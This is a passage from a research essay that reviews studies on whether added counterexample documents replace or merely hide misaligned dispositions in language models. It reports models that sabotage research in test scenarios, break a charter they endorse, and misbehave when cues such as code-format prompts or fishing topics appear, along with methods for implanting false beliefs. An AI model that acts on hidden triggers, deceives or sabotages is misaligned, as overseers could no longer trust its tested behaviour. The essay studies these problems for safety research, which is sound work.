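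Testing these predictions would be expensive because a developer would have to pretrain two models large enough for agent work, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and give both the same later training. Filtering only the midtraining text would cost far less, but a negative result would be weak evidence that deletion from the whole corpus also fails.

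## Does added text replace the old disposition or only hide it?

Adding counterexample documents leaves the offending ones in the corpus, so the model trains on both. If the model then scores well on tests, the new behaviour may have replaced the old one, or the model may have learned both and still produce the old one when a prompt resembles the offending documents.

### What would count as replacement

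If the new behaviour has replaced the old one, it should hold when someone argues against it, when the AI in the scenario has a different name, when the prompt contains reminders of the old text, and after further training on harmless material. The model's internal activity should show no sign that the new behaviour is a pretence. Restoring the old behaviour should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

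That last condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who has forgotten their school French usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, which shows that they kept some of it. Similarly, a model could pass every conversation test and still relearn deception from a few examples.

No published study seems to have run all of these tests on one model. The evidence comes from different models, some trained on facts and others on dispositions.

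### Do added beliefs survive an argument?

The most thorough tests concern facts. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model trained on synthetic documents only repeats a false claim or treats it like something it learned in pretraining. They chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility and trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. The most plausible claims concerned events after the model's training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The second grade was false accounts of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour. The third was technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete that absorbs methane. The least plausible claims contradicted basic science, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square.

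One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far such a belief spread, the researchers gave the trained models tasks that involved it only indirectly. One was to write code for a smart oven, and another was to estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how long ovens last. The models usually worked from the false belief, except with the least plausible claims.

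The researchers then tried to argue the models out of their false beliefs. In one system prompt, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this weakened the beliefs only slightly. When Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns of a debate pointing out contradictions, the trained models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong. Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, kept its false beliefs about equally well with no reasoning and with about 1,200 tokens of it.

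These tests can distinguish a deep change from a shallow one, because other methods failed them. A persuasive system prompt made the original model use a false claim in its work, but the model often dropped the claim under pressure. Direct edits to the weights that store a fact did poorly on almost every test.

Training on some of the claims that contradict basic science came closer to hiding the old disposition than replacing it. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the same law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as an error. It had kept both versions, and which one appeared depended on the form of the question.

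### From facts to dispositions

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say that beliefs about what is right or desirable remain to be tested. The plausibility of well-behaved AIs gives some reason for optimism. The unedited model in the main comparison by Tice and colleagues already chose the aligned answer 55% of the time, so a well-behaved AI can't have been as implausible to it as a new law of gravity. Stories about trustworthy AIs contradict much of what a model has learned about AIs but nothing basic about the world. In that respect they resemble the false accounts of recent events, which models accepted readily.

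But a model's belief in a fact mostly determines what it says, whereas a disposition has to determine what it does, and the models trained by Baines and colleagues could endorse a charter while breaking it. Debate also tests a false belief by contradicting it, while a disposition against deception is tested when deceiving would benefit the model. If a model won an argument about honesty, that would be weak evidence that it stays honest when telling the truth will get it shut down.

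### Changing the name

A disposition might also belong to one character the model plays and not to the model as a whole. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when Kutasov and colleagues gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research in a scenario where the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The model still misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude.

This result concerns ordinary safety training, not added documents, but it shows what a partly hidden disposition looks like. The same test would be easy to run on a model trained with counterexamples, and the result would be informative. It would also be relevant in practice, since many companies build assistants on someone else's model and give them new names.

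For documents, the closest evidence comes from models' descriptions of themselves. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, then asked open-ended questions about values in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers to the two forms differed, even when later training included conversations in which the assistant gave good answers in line with the constitution. The gap appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model. The researchers conclude that the model does not fully identify with Claude.

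The gap between the two answers may have a less worrying explanation, since a question addressed to "you" could bring out habits from chat training, such as hedging about whether an AI has views at all. But a document about Claude teaches a model about a third party, and the model must then apply the lesson to itself. If it did so incompletely, we would also expect a gap.

Kutasov and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AIs partly to address this problem. The stories were meant to improve the model's expectations of AIs in general, so that if it dropped the Claude character, it would fall back on a better one. Documents that give the AI many names, or none, should change more characters than documents about a single named assistant.

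### Cues that bring the old behaviour back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for cues other than names. Their work is the closest there is to a direct test of whether added text only hides a disposition. It builds on the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers added good examples, which developers have proposed as a remedy, and then tested the models with both ordinary questions and questions that contained some reminder of the bad examples.

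In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers to non-programming questions as Python code, 22% of them were misaligned, with insecure code making up only 20% of the mixture. A developer who tested the model only without that system prompt would have concluded that the good examples had solved the problem.

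The subject of a question can also be the cue. Another model was trained on recipes, of which only the fish recipes were harmful. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness was the same as before training.

A cue can bring back the unwanted behavior even when it means the opposite of the original cue. In a third experiment, the training prompt instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. A later prompt instructing it never to do so brought back the unwanted character in many of the trained models, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

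The results were much better when the good examples came after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the code-format prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt but still very low. This order is closer to that of most recent experiments, which add counterexamples at the end of training. The amounts of good and bad text also differed between the two experiments, so the order may not fully explain the better results.

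Pretraining text about treacherous AIs has distinctive cues, such as dramatic narration, a laboratory about to switch off an AI, and names like Skynet. If every counterexample read like a textbook, a model might learn to expect good behavior from AIs in textbooks but still expect bad behavior in thrillers. Tice and colleagues used science fiction passages and film summaries as well as papers and news reports, which should make that division harder to learn. They did not test their models with thriller-style prompts.

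Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that small open models learned little or nothing when trained only on a set of bad examples. When the researchers added clean, contrasting examples to the set, the models learned the bad behaviour but showed it mainly when a particular cue was present. In one experiment, adding the clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under the cue from 7% to 16%. Without the cue, the share stayed about the same as in the untrained model.

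Their explanation is that the bad examples always contain both a task and a cue, so nothing in them shows which of the two the behaviour goes with. Training on them tends to link the behaviour to the task, so it rarely appears in other tasks. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the cue instead. The effect was strongest when the clean examples most resembled the bad ones, and unrelated text usually had little or no such effect.

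This is a concern for counterexamples, which are deliberately written to resemble the offending documents. If two matched stories differ in one incidental feature as well as in what the AI does, a model could learn to use that feature as a cue for when to misbehave. However, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on purpose-built data and did not test pretraining. The offending text in a web corpus shares no single cue, and its effect on behaviour does not depend on clean data.

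Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a text's source, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources. Slocum and colleagues put a fixed tag of this kind on every synthetic document, but the tag did not confine the change, since their models' new beliefs appeared in ordinary use without it.

### Does further training uncover the old behaviour?

A hidden disposition might also return during later, unrelated training. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of harmless conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Developers often use this kind of material to improve a finished model's skills. Misalignment rates stayed at about their level at the end of post-training, whatever text the models had been pretrained on.

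A draft from December 2025 had reported the opposite. After further training, the unedited model and the one trained on misaligned documents returned to their rates from before post-training, which seemed to show that post-training had only covered up what pretraining had taught. The filtered model and the one trained on counterexamples stayed well behaved or improved. The researchers then repeated the test with about six times as much further training and a slightly different mixture. By then they had also trained new models, with the synthetic documents spread through pretraining as well as midtraining. The pattern disappeared, and they concluded that they had mostly read a pattern into noise, though they could not explain why the first result had looked so clear.

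The later result deserves more weight, because a real tendency to revert should have become stronger with more training. But it is limited evidence about counterexamples. Post-training had barely changed the rate of the filtered model or the model with counterexamples, so neither could revert far. The model with misaligned documents is the most informative, because post-training had roughly halved its rate, and the rate stayed down.

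The test therefore shows that harmless training did not undo post-training. It does not show whether the counterexamples had only hidden the old disposition, because their influence was already part of the base model. One could test that by giving a model its counterexamples only at the very end and checking whether it later drifts back towards its rate before they were added. Further training can weaken the effect of added text in some cases. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model, for example, the concern for animals faded after training on unrelated chat examples.

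The expectation that models revert comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which calls this tendency elasticity and describes it with a theorem. Suppose a model has learned a large dataset D₁, such as its pretraining text, and a much smaller one D₂, such as its alignment data. A little training on a third dataset then worsens the model's fit to both. Under the theorem's assumptions, the fit to D₂ worsens about k times as fast as the fit to D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

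The theorem looks discouraging for added text. Half a billion tokens of counterexamples in a corpus of 550 billion would give k = 1,100, and even 5.5 billion tokens would give k = 100. The theorem depends only on the sizes of the datasets, so according to it, putting the counterexamples early or late would make no difference. But it assumes that the datasets are unrelated. Counterexamples draw on ideas about honesty and responsibility that appear throughout ordinary text, so the rest of the corpus may help preserve their effect.

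In experiments, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models on each of three alignment datasets, saving copies along the way. They then compared how hard it was to train a later copy to imitate an earlier one with how hard it was to do the reverse. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a tiny margin. This may be partly because the earlier copies' answers were more predictable.

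In their other experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but got worse faster during the second round of training and ended up worse than the others. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

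That training pushed directly towards the bad behaviour, unlike the Python problems and multiple-choice questions, so the two studies do not contradict each other. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) offers a way to connect them. It extends the idea of elasticity to single training examples and finds that the ones that cause the most reversion are those whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. Harmful advice is nearly always such an example, and a correct solution to a programming exercise hardly ever is.

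More good text did not always make the change more fragile. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, more of it helped the model retain the rules of an invented programming language through later training, though that training did not contradict the rules.

### Signs inside the model

A model might act on a belief while its internal activity still marks the belief as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by training a probe, which reads a network's internal activity, on ordinary true and false statements and then applying it to the implanted claims. Except for the most implausible claims, the probe usually classified the implanted false claim as true and the fact it contradicted as false. On this test, the old belief seems to have been replaced rather than hidden.

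They then ran a harder test, implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model and training new probes specifically to find any direction in its activity that separated false from true, including for claims the probe had not trained on. The probes failed on all the claims about events after the model's training text ended and on three of the five about earlier events, but caught most of the rest.

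A detectable difference does not necessarily mean disbelief. One such probe was partly picking up how ordinary a text sounded, and the synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than normal web pages. Counterexamples could have the same problem. If everyone in the corpus is astonished that the AI told the truth, the documents would teach the right behaviour but also mark it as unusual.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a newer method called a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words it would tend to make the model produce. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while a model processed a false claim. These words appeared often in the original model but rarely in one trained on 10,000 documents about the claim, although the trained model still registered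 other false claims as false.

As a side effect, however, models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell whether things were real or fictional. The researchers tested this by asking about various things, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The models' scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Nobody seems to have run this test on a model trained on counterexamples, many of which describe imaginary AIs, incidents and films as if they existed.

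Training on added documents can also change a model's internal activity when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specially trained models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents, with the same models before that training. They ran each pair on the first few words of random web pages and averaged the difference in internal activity. When they added this difference to the trained model's activity as it wrote, it produced text resembling its training documents, even when asked for a joke. An AI agent that could see such results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. A similar agent without them identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions to the models.

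The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by favouring baking all the time. In two of the three models they examined closely, cancelling this bias made the model better at predicting ordinary text and worse at predicting the training documents.

Such a trace suggests that training added a layer on top of what the model knew more than it revised that knowledge, but most of the trace can be avoided. When the researchers mixed in ordinary web text, even one page for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with as many pages as documents, their agents could no longer reliably name the documents' subject. The mixing also weakened the implanted belief in one small model. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Counterexamples that make up 1% of a varied corpus should therefore leave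 a much weaker trace than the same documents used in a separate training stage, which is a reason to dilute late additions with ordinary text.

All of these methods look for signs of the new material, but it would be more useful to look for signs of the old disposition. Researchers could record the unedited model's activity as it chooses misaligned answers, then check whether the same pattern appears in the model trained with counterexamples, perhaps suppressed in a later layer. Tice and colleagues have released their models partly to allow such comparisons.

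### Would deletion pass the same tests?

In principle, deletion has the advantage of leaving the model no old disposition to return to. Ji and colleagues similarly recommend cleaning the pretraining data because this changes the large dataset that the model reverts toward, although they add that it is not cost-effective.

In the best evidence on this question, deletion did not protect models from later misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on subtly dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned after each kind of advice, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistently better results than the others. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model produced a statement that society should strictly enforce gender roles. After training on the financial advice, the model with counterexamples produced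 an answer that made absolute censorship a world ruler's first act.

Neither answer sounds much like a machine from science fiction. The models could have learned such answers from text by or about domineering people in the rest of the corpus, which a filter for text about AI would not remove. That fits the explanation in *Deep Ignorance* for why deletion works better on knowledge than on dispositions.

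The same experiment offers some reassurance about added text. If the counterexamples had only hidden a bad disposition, harmful training might have brought it out more strongly in the model trained on them than in the filtered model, which had less of one. That did not consistently happen. But the researchers compared the models only after the harmful training was complete, when all of them were behaving badly, so the comparison could not show whether some had changed faster than others.

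Deletion has hardly been tried on the other tests. The filtered model kept its misalignment rate through the harmless further training, but it had no different earlier rate to return to. It has not been tested with changes of name, thriller-style prompts, or a determined argument for deceiving its developers, and it might handle the argument badly because it was trained on so few like it. A filter also judges documents one at a time. Clarke and colleagues point out that this can miss examples that are harmless alone but harmful in combination.

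A small experiment could compare the edits under the hardest test, which is further training on misaligned examples. Tice and colleagues trained one model on counterexamples with the offending text still in the corpus, and another on counterexamples after filtering that text out. The two scored about the same after post-training. Researchers could train both models on misaligned examples in small steps, a hundred and then a few hundred more, as Ji and colleagues did with unsafe answers, and record how many examples it takes for each to reach the same misalignment rate. If the unfiltered model takes far fewer, the counterexamples had only hidden the old disposition. If the two take about the same number, filtering added no protection against relearning beyond what the counterexamples already provided.
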